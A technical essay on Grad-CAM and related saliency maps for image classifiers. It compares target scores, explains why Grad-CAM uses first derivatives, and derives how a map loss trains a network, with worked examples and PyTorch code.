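A 2022 method by Wang and Wang uses the same weights on the other classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested it independently in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on bird photographs and used images where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each class, they kept the regions with positive values in its raw Grad-CAM map and blurred the rest. They then measured how the network divided its probability between the top two classes.

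On the original images, the runner-up's average share was 28.8%. Keeping the positive region of its logit map raised the share to 46.1%, and using its probability map instead raised it to 75.9%. The top class's share rose from 71.2% to 74.7% with the logit map and to 85.8% with the probability map. Eriksson and colleagues blurred equal amounts for both methods, so the size of the regions doesn't explain the gap.

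The measure does favour the probability map, because both compare two classes. In another of their experiments, each gradient was good at changing the score it came from. They used nine networks and changed the pixels of ImageNet pictures in the direction of different gradients. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit, while following the contrastive gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. The probability is the more relevant score for a map loss that is meant to change what a classifier bases its decisions on.

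The gains in *Finer-CAM* are smaller. Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values and measured how much more the confidence fell for the correct class than for the most similar class. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the difference was 0.101 with Grad-CAM and 0.112 with Finer-CAM. The localisation score rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on the same dataset. On photographs of cars, it rose only from 0.561 to 0.565.

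*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that CAM methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while other gradient-based methods localised better with logits. All these tests used networks that were already trained, so they don't show what happens when the optimiser adjusts the network to improve the map.

### Which scores training studies use

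Most map losses use the logit of the true class. Hundal and colleagues do this for their image classifiers, as did Schöttl in 2020. Schöttl also suggested adding loss terms to discourage strong maps for the other classes when the image contains only the true class. These terms would add some contrast between classes without changing the target score.

For inspecting a finished network, the predicted class is often a better choice than the correct one. Cai uses it because the correct label may be unavailable and because errors need explaining too. In one example, a ResNet-18 misclassifies a tiger shark as a hammerhead, and the map for "hammerhead" highlights only the tail. In a map loss, using the predicted class is risky. If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat early in training, the loss would move the evidence for "cat" onto the dog.

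For a yes/no attribute such as wearing glasses, many networks output a single logit s and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This logit is already the log-odds of "yes", so there is no second logit for it to share a common part with. But when s is negative and the answer is "no", ordinary Grad-CAM still shows the evidence for "yes".

*Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value of s instead. When s is negative, this reverses the sign of the gradient of s, so the map shows the evidence for whichever answer the network gave. The paper shows that this matches the usual practice of using the predicted class's score in a model with separate outputs for "yes" and "no". It uses these maps to measure bias in trained classifiers. For example, in a dataset of celebrity faces, the maps for "wearing lipstick" closely resembled the maps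 for "male", and covered the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Using the absolute value in a map loss would carry the same risk as using the predicted class.

Reinforcement learning has no correct label to determine which score to use. Hundal and colleagues trained game-playing agents with two outputs: an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the total future reward from the current state. They compute the map from the critic's estimate, a single number with no softmax, so adding to it changes the prediction. However, the map shows what raises the estimated reward, which may differ from what makes the agent turn left or shoot. A loss on this map can directly affect the choice of action only through layers that the actor and critic share.

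### A direct comparison on chest radiographs

Faruqui and Dubey compared seven target scores in a map loss in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*. They used VinDr-CXR, a public set of chest radiographs with boxes drawn by radiologists, and trained a separate yes/no classifier for each of seven abnormalities. Each classifier was a pretrained DenseNet-121 with two output logits, z₀ for "absent" and z₁ for "present". The map loss applied only to images that had the abnormality and a box.

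One of the seven scores was z₁ alone. The other six were the difference z₁ − z₀, its absolute value and its square, and the same three versions of p₁ − p₀, the difference in probabilities. An ordinary baseline was an eighth option. Training one model for each combination of these eight options, four loss weights from 0.25 to 1 and seven abnormalities gave 224 models.

Most of the scores gave similar accuracy, but their maps differed more. Scores based on logit differences placed the maps inside the boxes more precisely than those based on probability differences, and the squared logit difference gave the most consistent results. The single logit did poorly on every measure of map quality. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that probabilities did worse because they saturate, that squaring discourages diffuse maps more strongly, and that the single logit did badly because it contains no contrast between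 the classes.

The first two explanations don't fit the mathematics of their method. What follows is our own inference from the published formulas. Write d for z₁ − z₀. With two classes, p₁ − p₀ equals tanh(d/2), which always increases with d. For any one image, the gradients of all six difference scores are therefore multiples of the gradient of d:

| Target score | Multiple of the gradient of d | When d = 4 | When d = −4 |
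|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| absolute value of d | 1 or −1 | 1 | −1 |
| d² | 2d | 8 | −8 |
| p₁ − p₀ | 2p₁p₀ | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| absolute value of p₁ − p₀ | 2p₁p₀ or −2p₁p₀ | 0.035 | −0.035 |
| (p₁ − p₀)² | 4p₁p₀(p₁ − p₀) | 0.068 | −0.068 |

Faruqui and Dubey rescale every map to between 0 and 1 before computing the loss, which cancels any positive multiple. When d is positive, all six scores therefore give the same rescaled map, loss and training gradient, so the saturation of probabilities matters only through numerical effects. For example, code often adds a small constant such as 10⁻⁸ to the denominator when it rescales. At d = 20, the multiple for p₁ − p₀ is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so that constant would shrink the map noticeably.

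Squaring can't strengthen the penalty either, because the rescaling removes the factor of 2d. The squared and absolute scores give different maps from the plain difference only when d is negative, which means the network has missed the abnormality. Their maps then show the evidence for "absent", and the loss moves that evidence into the box around the abnormality. This should make these scores worse, if anything, yet the squared logit difference performed best. With only one model per combination, some of the gaps may be random variation between training runs.

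The single logit is different because it includes the part common to both logits. The task loss pushes the two sets of head weights in exactly opposite directions, so their sum stays near its random starting value unless weight decay or the map loss changes it. That could make the maps noisier. But the common part also gives the optimiser an extra way to reduce the map loss, which should have improved the scores. We can't tell which effect was stronger, so the poor result is only weak evidence for Faruqui and Dubey's explanation.

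The loss as printed also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser could not use it. After rescaling, the loss sets the highest half of the map's cells to 1 and the rest to 0, then measures the share of the 1s that fall outside the boxes. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every cell at the same 0 or 1, so the loss doesn't change. Yet Faruqui and Dubey report that the map loss fell during training. The paper links no code and mentions no smooth substitute for the threshold, so we don't know what gradient the optimiser used.

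Their results suggest that it followed something else. Their top-saliency precision is the share of the 1s that fall inside the boxes, which equals 1 minus the printed loss. Giving that loss more weight should therefore raise the precision, but the precision fell as the weight increased. They attribute the fall to lower weights giving broader maps, which are more likely to overlap the boxes. But the threshold keeps about half the cells however broad the map is, unless many cells are tied.

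All-saliency precision, which uses the map's continuous values instead of 0s and 1s, rose steadily with the weight. We would expect this pattern if the code had trained on the continuous values. Such a loss would have a usable gradient, but the six difference scores would still give identical rescaled maps whenever d is positive.

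## Why does Grad-CAM use only first derivatives?

A Grad-CAM map contains only first derivatives, although training on it also requires second derivatives. The derivatives the optimiser needs don't determine which ones the map should contain, and in many networks higher derivatives would add nothing to the map.

### The channel weight as a linear approximation

A Taylor approximation predicts a function near a known point from its derivatives at that point, and the first-order version uses only the slopes. Write g for the slope of the logit with respect to one activation. If we change the activations by small amounts δ, then

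$$y^c(A+\delta) \approx y^c(A) + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^k\,\delta_{ij}^k$$

Adding the same small ε to all Z cells of channel k should change the logit by about εZα_k^c. The channel weight α_k^c is therefore the logit's average sensitivity to a cell in that channel.

To estimate how much each activation contributes to the logit, we set δ to −A, which removes all the activations. The formula then predicts that the logit falls by the sum of all the products gA. HiResCAM adds up these products across channels at each position, while Grad-CAM first replaces each slope g with its channel's average.

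*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) derives Grad-CAM by writing the logit as a function of the channel averages and showing that each channel's contribution is its average times the logit's slope with respect to that average. This requires a head that uses only the averages, as a pooled linear head does. VGG-16's head uses the individual cells, so Grad-CAM approximates it by treating it as linear and using a single slope for all the cells in a channel.

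A second-order approximation would add a term for how the slopes themselves change:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of activations. Its off-diagonal entries measure interactions, where the effect of one activation depends on the value of another.

### Why second derivatives vanish in a ReLU head

A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. As long as no ReLU in the head switches on or off, the head only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the logit is linear in the activations. The first-order formula is then exact and the Hessian is zero. At the point where a ReLU switches, the slope jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist.

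For example, suppose a head responds only when it finds two parts of an object together:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$$

With a = b = 2, the logit is 1 and both first derivatives are 1. The second derivatives are all zero, even though the activations interact. If a were zero, a small change in b would not affect the logit.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that Hessian methods therefore find no interactions at all in ReLU networks. Its remedy is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve whose sharpness is set by a number β:

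$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$$

*SmoothHess* (2023) instead averages the network's output over random noise around the input. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interactions in image classifiers, still has to replace the ReLU with a smooth function first.

A second-order map of a smoothed network depends partly on β, which sets how much we smooth. In the example, the second derivative for the pair a and b is about 0.2 with β = 1, but only 0.0005 with β = 10. As β grows, the curvature concentrates at the point where the ReLU switches. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a Hessian for this limit that has a value only when we integrate it over a range of inputs.

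Many transformers, by contrast, use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU whose slope changes gradually, so its second derivative isn't zero. Attention layers also create curvature because they multiply tokens by weights computed from those same tokens. But the second derivatives still depend on the chosen layer. Swin has a pooled linear head, so the logit is linear in the final tokens and its second derivatives with respect to them are zero.

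Cai tested a second-order map called ShapleyCAM, which replaces each slope g with the corresponding entry of

$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}HA$$

and then averages over positions as Grad-CAM does. The code never builds the full Hessian. It computes only the product HA, which takes one extra backward pass. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, the run took 40 minutes instead of 30. A combined quality score out of 100 rose from 78.64 to 78.77. It rewards maps that highlight little of the image, preserve the network's confidence when it sees only the highlighted parts, and change little when recomputed from those parts.

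We should expect a small gain from second derivatives in ResNet, because Cai took the feature maps just before pooling, where every logit is linear in them. The only curvature came from the target score, which adds the log-probability to the logit. In Swin, Cai also tried a layer before the last attention step, where the network itself has curvature, but both Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM failed to beat random channel weights there on the main measures. Cai suggests that polynomials, including second-order ones, approximate attention poorly.

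### Grad-CAM++ and its position weights

Grad-CAM++ is the best-known map defined with higher derivatives. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) designed it for pictures with several objects of the same class. In their example, three channels detect a pattern in 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid, respectively. The slope is 1 where the pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object almost disappears from the map.

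Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight, which we can call β_ij^k (unrelated to the β in SoftPlus), and ignores negative slopes:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}^k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

Y is the target score. To find the position weights, Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from the form of CAM, where the score equals the sum of each channel's weight times its total activation. They insert the formula for w, leave out the ReLU, differentiate twice with respect to one activation and solve for β:

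$$\beta_{ij}^k = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + Y'''\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k}$$

Here Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives with respect to A_ij^k. If Y were the logit of a ReLU network, both would be zero and the formula would give 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore use Y = exp(y^c), which is smooth in the logit. Since the logit's own second derivative is zero, differentiating the exponential only brings down another factor of g each time:

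$$Y' = e^{y^c}g,\qquad Y'' = e^{y^c}g^2,\qquad Y''' = e^{y^c}g^3$$

The exponentials cancel, and for any nonzero g the position weight reduces to

$$\beta_{ij}^k = \frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum A^k} = \frac{1}{2+g\sum A^k}$$

The usual code therefore needs one backward pass and computes no second or third derivatives. The curvature in the definition comes from the exponential rather than the network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) still lists ratios of higher-order derivatives among the reasons Grad-CAM++ maps may be unstable.

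We can apply the formula to the cat logit from the two-channel example. The first channel has a slope of 0.5 in every cell and a total activation of 6, so each position weight is 1/(2 + 3) = 0.2. Ignoring the factor exp(y^c), which is the same for every channel, the channel weight is 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second channel has a slope of −0.25, so it drops out. The map is

$$0.4\begin{bmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1.6&0.8\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

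The top-right cell is now half as bright as the top-left one, compared with a quarter in the Grad-CAM map, because the second channel no longer lowers its value. The position weights did not cause this change, because with a pooled linear head the slope is the same in every cell, so all positions in a channel get the same weight.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16. They multiplied each ImageNet picture by its map, which darkens the parts with low values, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The average fall was 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to 13 people with no background in the field. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes, Grad-CAM received 22%, and the rest went to "same".

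### Grad-CAM with positive gradients only

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that the position weights contribute little to this improvement. They compare Grad-CAM++ with a simpler method, which they call Grad-CAM+, that sets negative slopes to zero and then takes an ordinary average. They had found this method in some code labelled "Grad-CAM".

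Lerma and Lucas first object to how Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the position weights. Each class has only one equation but an unknown weight for every position in every channel, so infinitely many sets of weights satisfy it. Differentiating the equation doesn't change this. Chattopadhyay and colleagues get a unique answer by treating the weights as constants, although the weights depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this with solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides as if α were constant, which gives α = 2x instead of α = x. The derivation also leaves out derivatives that involve two different activations.

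The exponential is arbitrary too. With exp(λy^c) as the score, for any positive λ, the same steps give

$$\beta_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{2+\lambda g\sum A^k}$$

and nothing in the argument favours λ = 1.

In practice, the product of g and the channel's total activation is usually small compared with 2. For a sample image in VGG-16, most position weights were between about 0.48 and 0.53, and they also clustered around one half across 10,000 photographs. If every position weight is one half, the weights only rescale the map, and Grad-CAM++ becomes Grad-CAM+.

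Lerma and Lucas then compared the methods on 4,219 photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each photograph by each method's map and ran the result through the network. For each pair of methods, they divided the correct class's probability under the first method by its probability under the second. The table gives the geometric mean of these ratios, so a value above 1 favours the method named first.

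| Comparison | Maps from logits | Maps from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the gain comes from dropping the negative slopes, though "equivalent" is slightly too strong for the logit maps, where a 6% difference remains. An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues supports this. On PASCAL VOC, confidence fell by 28.5% with Grad-CAM and 19.5% with Grad-CAM++, but by 32.4% when they kept the position weights and allowed negative slopes.

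Lerma and Lucas also warn that the formula is unstable because its denominator can approach zero. They found position weights as extreme as −1.4 million. This is less of a problem for a CNN whose feature maps come out of a ReLU. The activations in each map can't sum to a negative number, so the denominator can approach zero only when g is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies those position weights by zero. When g is positive, the position weight is at most one half. Transformer activations can be negative, so the instability could affect a transformer's map.

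The benefit of dropping negative slopes also seems to depend on the test. In Cai's experiments, ResNet-50's confidence fell by 13.8% with Grad-CAM and 14.3% with Grad-CAM++. Cai argues that Grad-CAM++ and similar methods tend to highlight the foreground regardless of the class being explained. This would be a drawback in a map loss, since a map could overlap well with the annotated object while showing little about the evidence for its class.

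### What a slope misses

A first derivative describes only small changes. In the two-part example, a slope of 1 implies that lowering a from 2 to 0 will reduce the logit by 2, but the logit can fall only from 1 to 0. Multiplying each activation by its slope gives contributions of 2 and 2, which add up to 4 instead of the logit's 1 because they leave out the bias of −3 inside the ReLU. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews FullGrad, which adds separate terms for such biases.

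Saturation can hide a contribution completely. Consider

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$$

The logit rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. At a = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient map shows nothing, even though removing a would reduce the logit from 1 to 0. The second derivative is also zero there, so it wouldn't help.

Path methods deal with this by taking first derivatives at many points. The best known, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual values. It averages the slope for each activation along that line and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the two-part example, both slopes are 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 after that. Each activation therefore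 contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the two contributions add up to the logit.

Deng and colleagues show that integrated gradients also accounts for interactions, even though it uses only first derivatives. For smooth functions, it divides each term of the Taylor series among the variables according to their powers. For example, it splits x₁x₂ equally but assigns two thirds of x₁²x₂ to x₁. By their analysis, Grad-CAM includes no interaction terms.

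*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) applies path averaging to Grad-CAM's weights, but averaging over 50 points takes about 50 times as many gradient calculations. For training, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) replaces the fixed baseline with other inputs from the same batch. It reports a tenfold gain in efficiency over earlier ways of training on attributions.

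The extra points are unnecessary for networks in which doubling the input always doubles the output, because the slopes are constant along the line to zero and one gradient gives the same answer as the whole path. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to compute attributions fast enough for use in training. A ReLU head without biases has this property, so the products gA in HiResCAM are exactly the integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over positions, which can still change the map.

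### Why training needs one more derivative

Training on a map that contains derivatives of order n requires derivatives of order n + 1. Grad-CAM maps contain first derivatives, so training on them requires second derivatives.

The zero Hessian of a ReLU head doesn't remove this requirement, because it concerns only changes in the activations. Take a head with two weights, u and v, and a ReLU that is on:

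$$y = u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(va) = uva$$

The slope with respect to a is uv, which doesn't change with a, so the second derivative with respect to a is zero. But the slope does change with the weights u and v. Its derivative is v with respect to u, and u with respect to v. The optimiser uses these mixed second derivatives to change the channel weights, and they would be missing if we detached those weights.

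| Map | Highest derivative in the map | Highest derivative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | First | Second |
| Grad-CAM++ as usually coded | First | Second |
| Grad-CAM++ in its general form | Third | Fourth |
| ShapleyCAM | Second | Third |
| Integrated gradients | First, at many points | Second, at each point |
| Score-CAM | None | First |

*Score-CAM* (2019) avoids gradients by using each feature map as a mask on the image and measuring the resulting class score. In principle, a loss on its map needs only first derivatives. But computing the map takes a forward pass for every channel, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Cai estimates that Score-CAM would take over 32 hours on the ImageNet pictures that Grad-CAM processes in 30 minutes, and a loss on the map would add this kind of delay to every pass through the training data.

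## What happens when a loss is backpropagated through the map?

Each cell of a raw map is the sum, over all channels, of the channel's weight times its activation in that cell. The optimiser can therefore lower a map loss by making a channel less active in the penalised region or by making the logit less sensitive to that channel. Only the change in sensitivity requires second derivatives.

### Two ways to change the map

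Write M_ij for the raw map's value in one cell, and r_ij for the slope of the map loss with respect to that value. Grad-CAM's final ReLU makes r_ij zero wherever the raw map is negative. For any weight or bias θ in the network, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial\theta} = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\sum_k\left(\alpha_k^c\,\frac{\partial A_{ij}^k}{\partial\theta} + A_{ij}^k\,\frac{\partial \alpha_k^c}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

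The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the feature maps while the channel weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights while the maps stay fixed.

A channel weight is an average of slopes, so its derivative is an average of second derivatives. If θ is in the head, these are mixed second derivatives, taken once with respect to θ and once with respect to an activation:

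$$\frac{\partial\alpha_k^c}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 y^c}{\partial\theta\,\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

If θ is in the backbone, it can affect the channel weights only by changing the activations. The chain rule then brings in the Hessian, the second derivatives of the logit with respect to pairs of activations:

$$\frac{\partial\alpha_k^c}{\partial\theta} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{m,a,b}\frac{\partial^2 y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k\,\partial A_{ab}^m}\,\frac{\partial A_{ab}^m}{\partial\theta}$$

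| Location of θ | Gradient through the feature maps | Gradient through the channel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Head | None, because the head comes after the feature maps | Mixed second derivatives |
| Backbone | First derivatives, scaled by the channel weights | Hessian of the logit |

Training software computes the slopes without building these tables of second derivatives. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the forward and backward passes as a single network of twice the depth and backpropagates through that. For Grad-CAM, the software records the operations of the forward pass, then those of the backward pass from the logit to the feature maps. It computes the map and the loss, then backpropagates through the recorded operations, starting with those of the backward pass. The result is one slope per parameter, which includes both terms.

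### Which weights learn in a ReLU network

A map loss can give the network a training signal even though the Hessian of a ReLU head is zero. Etmann shows that a penalty on gradients changes with the network's weights, though not with its biases. If the penalty stayed constant under small changes to all the parameters, gradient descent would fail immediately.

We can see why in a head with one hidden layer:

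$$y = w_2^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1A+b_1)+b_2$$

Here A is a list of all the activations in all the feature maps. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit whose ReLU is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The slopes of the logit are

$$g = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = W_1^{\top}D\,w_2$$

Both sets of weights appear in this formula, but the biases don't. The activations affect it only through D, which stays the same until a ReLU switches on or off.

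Now let s be the list of slopes of the map loss with respect to the entries of g. For every cell in channel k, the entry of s is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}A_{ij}^k$$

The gradients through the channel weights are then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial w_2} = D\,W_1 s,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial W_1} = D\,w_2\,s^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial b_1}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{map}}}{\partial b_2}=0$$

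These formulas closely resemble ordinary backpropagation. The gradient of the logit with respect to W₁ is D w₂ Aᵀ, and the gradient of the map loss has the same form, with s in place of the activations A.

Adding a bias to the earlier head with one hidden unit shows the same thing in numbers:

$$y = u\,\mathrm{ReLU}(va+b)$$

If u = 2, v = 3, a = 1 and b = −1, the logit is 4 and its slope with respect to a is uv = 6, so a one-cell map has the value 6 × 1 = 6. If the loss is this value, its slope is 3 with respect to u and 2 with respect to v. Raising b to 0 increases the logit to 6 but leaves the map at 6. Lowering b below −3 switches off the ReLU, and the map drops to 0. The gradient with respect to b is zero on both sides of this jump, so it gives gradient descent no information about the jump.

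Etmann checked the same behaviour in a small ReLU network trained to approximate a sine curve. He varied one weight and one bias in the second hidden layer and measured the slope of the output with respect to the input. Between jumps, the slope changed linearly with the weight and didn't change with the bias.

The backbone gets no gradient through the channel weights in this network. The map loss still trains it through the activations, which Grad-CAM multiplies by the channel weights. In the one-unit example, the loss has a slope of 6 with respect to a, all of it from this multiplication.

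Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give a similar derivation in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They want to stop a model from relying on a concept, such as the background of a photograph, which they represent as a direction v in the activations. Their simplest penalty is the square of the output's slope along v. For a ReLU head of any depth, they show that each weight update has the same form as an ordinary update, except that v passes forward through the network instead of the activations, and the biases are left out. In a map loss, the vector s takes the place of v. The main difference is that v represents one concept for the whole dataset, while s depends on the image and on which parts of its map the loss penalises.

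Fel and colleagues also find that penalizing the slope alone sends no gradient to the biases or to the layers before the chosen activations. If they multiply the slope by the amount of the concept present in the activations, those earlier layers receive a gradient. Grad-CAM already includes a multiplication of this kind.

### One training step on the cat map

In the two-channel example, the head weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, and the raw map is

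$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\0&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose an annotator marks only the top-left cell as relevant, and the map loss is the sum of the Grad-CAM map over the other three cells. After the ReLU, only the top-right cell contributes, so the loss is 0.5.

Both feature maps have an activation of 2 in that cell, and each channel weight is a quarter of its head weight. The cell's value is therefore

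$$\frac{w_1}{4}\times 2+\frac{w_2}{4}\times 2 = 0.5\,w_1+0.5\,w_2$$

where w₁ and w₂ are now the two head weights for "cat". The loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to each of them. With respect to the two activations in the top-right cell, its slopes are the channel weights, 0.5 and −0.25.

In this simplified example, the optimiser takes one step against these slopes, with a step size of 0.5, and changes the activations directly. In a real network, it would have to change the backbone's weights instead.

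| What the step changes | Penalised cell | Allowed cell | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Head weights only | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Activations only | 0.344 | 2 | 1.344 |
| Both | 0.102 | 1.75 | 0.602 |

Reducing the head weights to 1.75 and −1.25 halves the loss, but also halves the logit and weakens the evidence in the allowed cell, because each head weight applies to its channel at every position. It also changes the cat logit of every other image that activates these channels.

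The step on the activations changes only the top-right cell, lowering A¹ from 2 to 1.75 and raising A² from 2 to 2.125. Raising A² reduces the loss because the second channel counts against "cat", so adding evidence against "cat" can hide misplaced evidence for it in the same cell.

The bottom-right cell, at −1, contributes no gradient in any of these cases. That does no harm for this loss, because the annotator doesn't want evidence for "cat" there. But a loss meant to brighten the map in a marked region would have a problem if the raw map was negative there, because the ReLU would block the gradient that could raise it.

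The task loss also limits the effect of the map loss. Suppose the picture shows a cat. The network gives "cat" a probability of 32%, so cross-entropy has a slope of (0.32 − 1) × 1.5 = −1.02 with respect to each head weight for "cat". The map loss adds 0.5λ to that slope. If λ is below about 2, the total is still negative, so the step on the head weights increases both of them and makes the penalised cell brighter. The weights increase by less than they would without the map loss.

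### What we lose by detaching the channel weights

Detaching the channel weights removes the second term of the product rule. In the cat example, this leaves only the step on the activations. The head then gets no gradient from the map loss, but the task loss still trains it.

For a ReLU head and a single logit, detaching leaves the backbone's gradient unchanged because the term it removes was already zero. Training with and without detaching can still diverge over many steps, since differences in the head change later gradients. In VGG-16, the head contains about nine tenths of the network's weights, so detaching prevents the map loss from updating most of the network.

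The head is an obvious place to stop a classifier from using some evidence. A backbone may need to represent grass to recognise a lawnmower, even though grass shouldn't count as evidence for a dog. Full training lets the map loss reduce the weight the head gives grass for "dog". With the channel weights detached, the map loss can only change the backbone, for example by making it respond less to grass. That would increase the task loss if other classes needed the feature.

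An experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests this distinction matters. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, to tell landbirds from waterbirds in 2,066 pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. They then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination, while training with their penalties gave 93% to 97.7%.

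When the penalty applied only to the slope, pictures with land and water backgrounds kept clearly different average activations, so the network still represented the background but no longer relied on it. When the penalty applied to the slope multiplied by the activation, the averages for the two backgrounds merged within each class of bird. Fel and colleagues conclude that the second penalty allows the earlier layers to erase the concept, and that detaching the activation factor would remove this option. A map loss that detaches the channel weights instead keeps only the gradient through the activations, so we might expect it to favour erasure, but their experiment didn't use Grad-CAM maps in the loss.

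Faruqui and Dubey detached the channel weights only for their transformers, so their results can't separate the effect of detaching from that of the architecture. Training the same network with and without detaching, from the same starting weights, would isolate the effect. Detaching is also useful for checking finished maps. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* detaches an internal gate to test whether the gate itself is shaping the map.

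### When the backbone also learns through the channel weights

The backbone's second term is no longer zero if the head is curved, as it is when the head contains attention. For a minimal version of the multiplication inside attention, take

$$y = a_1a_2$$

with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. The slope with respect to a₁ is 3, so its contribution to the map is 3 × 2 = 6. Suppose the loss penalises that contribution. If we detach the slope, the optimiser can lower only a₁. With the full gradient it can also lower a₂, because the slope of 3 is a₂ itself.

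For a transformer map taken before the last attention layer, detaching therefore changes the backbone's gradient as well as the head's. A smooth activation function such as GELU has a similar effect, and it also gives a gradient to the biases in hidden layers. Batch normalisation also adds curvature during training, because it divides activations by their spread across the batch.

Automatic differentiation sets the second derivative of a ReLU to zero where its slope jumps. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) tests the effect of this omission by training networks with a penalty on gradients, using a ReLU with an artificial second derivative and a GELU with its second derivative switched off. The added second derivative helped the penalty work with ReLU, and GELU lost its advantage when its own was removed. These penalties weren't map losses,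 but the result shows that a gradient of zero can leave out useful information about nearby jumps.

The target score can add curvature too. If the map starts from the probability of "cat" instead of its logit, every slope contains the factor p_cat p_dog. In the example, this factor is 0.218 and rises at a rate of 0.078 as the bias for "cat" increases. Even with a pooled linear head, the head's biases now affect the map, and so do any activations that change the probability. Etmann found a similar effect in his sine-curve network, where penalizing the gradient of the loss gave the bias a nonzero gradient, but penalizing the gradient of the output did not.

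Lerma and Lucas note that starting from the probability is generally easier to code, so a developer may do so without intending to change which parameters learn. The log-odds score avoids this change when there are two classes. With more classes, the optimiser can change the mixture of other classes that the score compares with the true class.

### Writing the loss in PyTorch

In the code below, `t` holds the correct labels, and `outside` is a mask at the map's resolution, with 1 in each cell the loss should penalise and 0 elsewhere.

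```python
A = backbone(x)                             # images × channels × height × width
logits = head(A)
score = logits.gather(1, t[:, None]).sum()  # add up the true-class logits

g = torch.autograd.grad(score, A, create_graph=True)[0]
alpha = g.mean(dim=(2, 3), keepdim=True)    # one weight per channel
cam = torch.relu((alpha * A).sum(dim=1))    # images × height × width

map_loss = (cam * outside).sum(dim=(1, 2)).mean()
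loss = task_loss(logits, t) + lam * map_loss
loss.backward()
```

Summing the logits across the batch lets one call compute the gradients for all the images. Each image still gets its own gradients unless the head mixes images, as batch normalisation does during training.

The option `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the backward pass. PyTorch's documentation lists the default as `False`, in which case `g` is a constant. To detach the channel weights on purpose, we change one line:

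```python
g = torch.autograd.grad(score, A, retain_graph=True)[0]
```

Here `retain_graph=True` keeps the record of the forward pass, which `loss.backward()` still needs, but doesn't record the backward pass. The first version doesn't have to set `retain_graph`, because it defaults to the value of `create_graph`. The similar names cause confusion, as in the forum thread *What's the difference between retain_graph and create_graph?*, where one user also reports that setting both uses much more memory than setting `retain_graph` alone.

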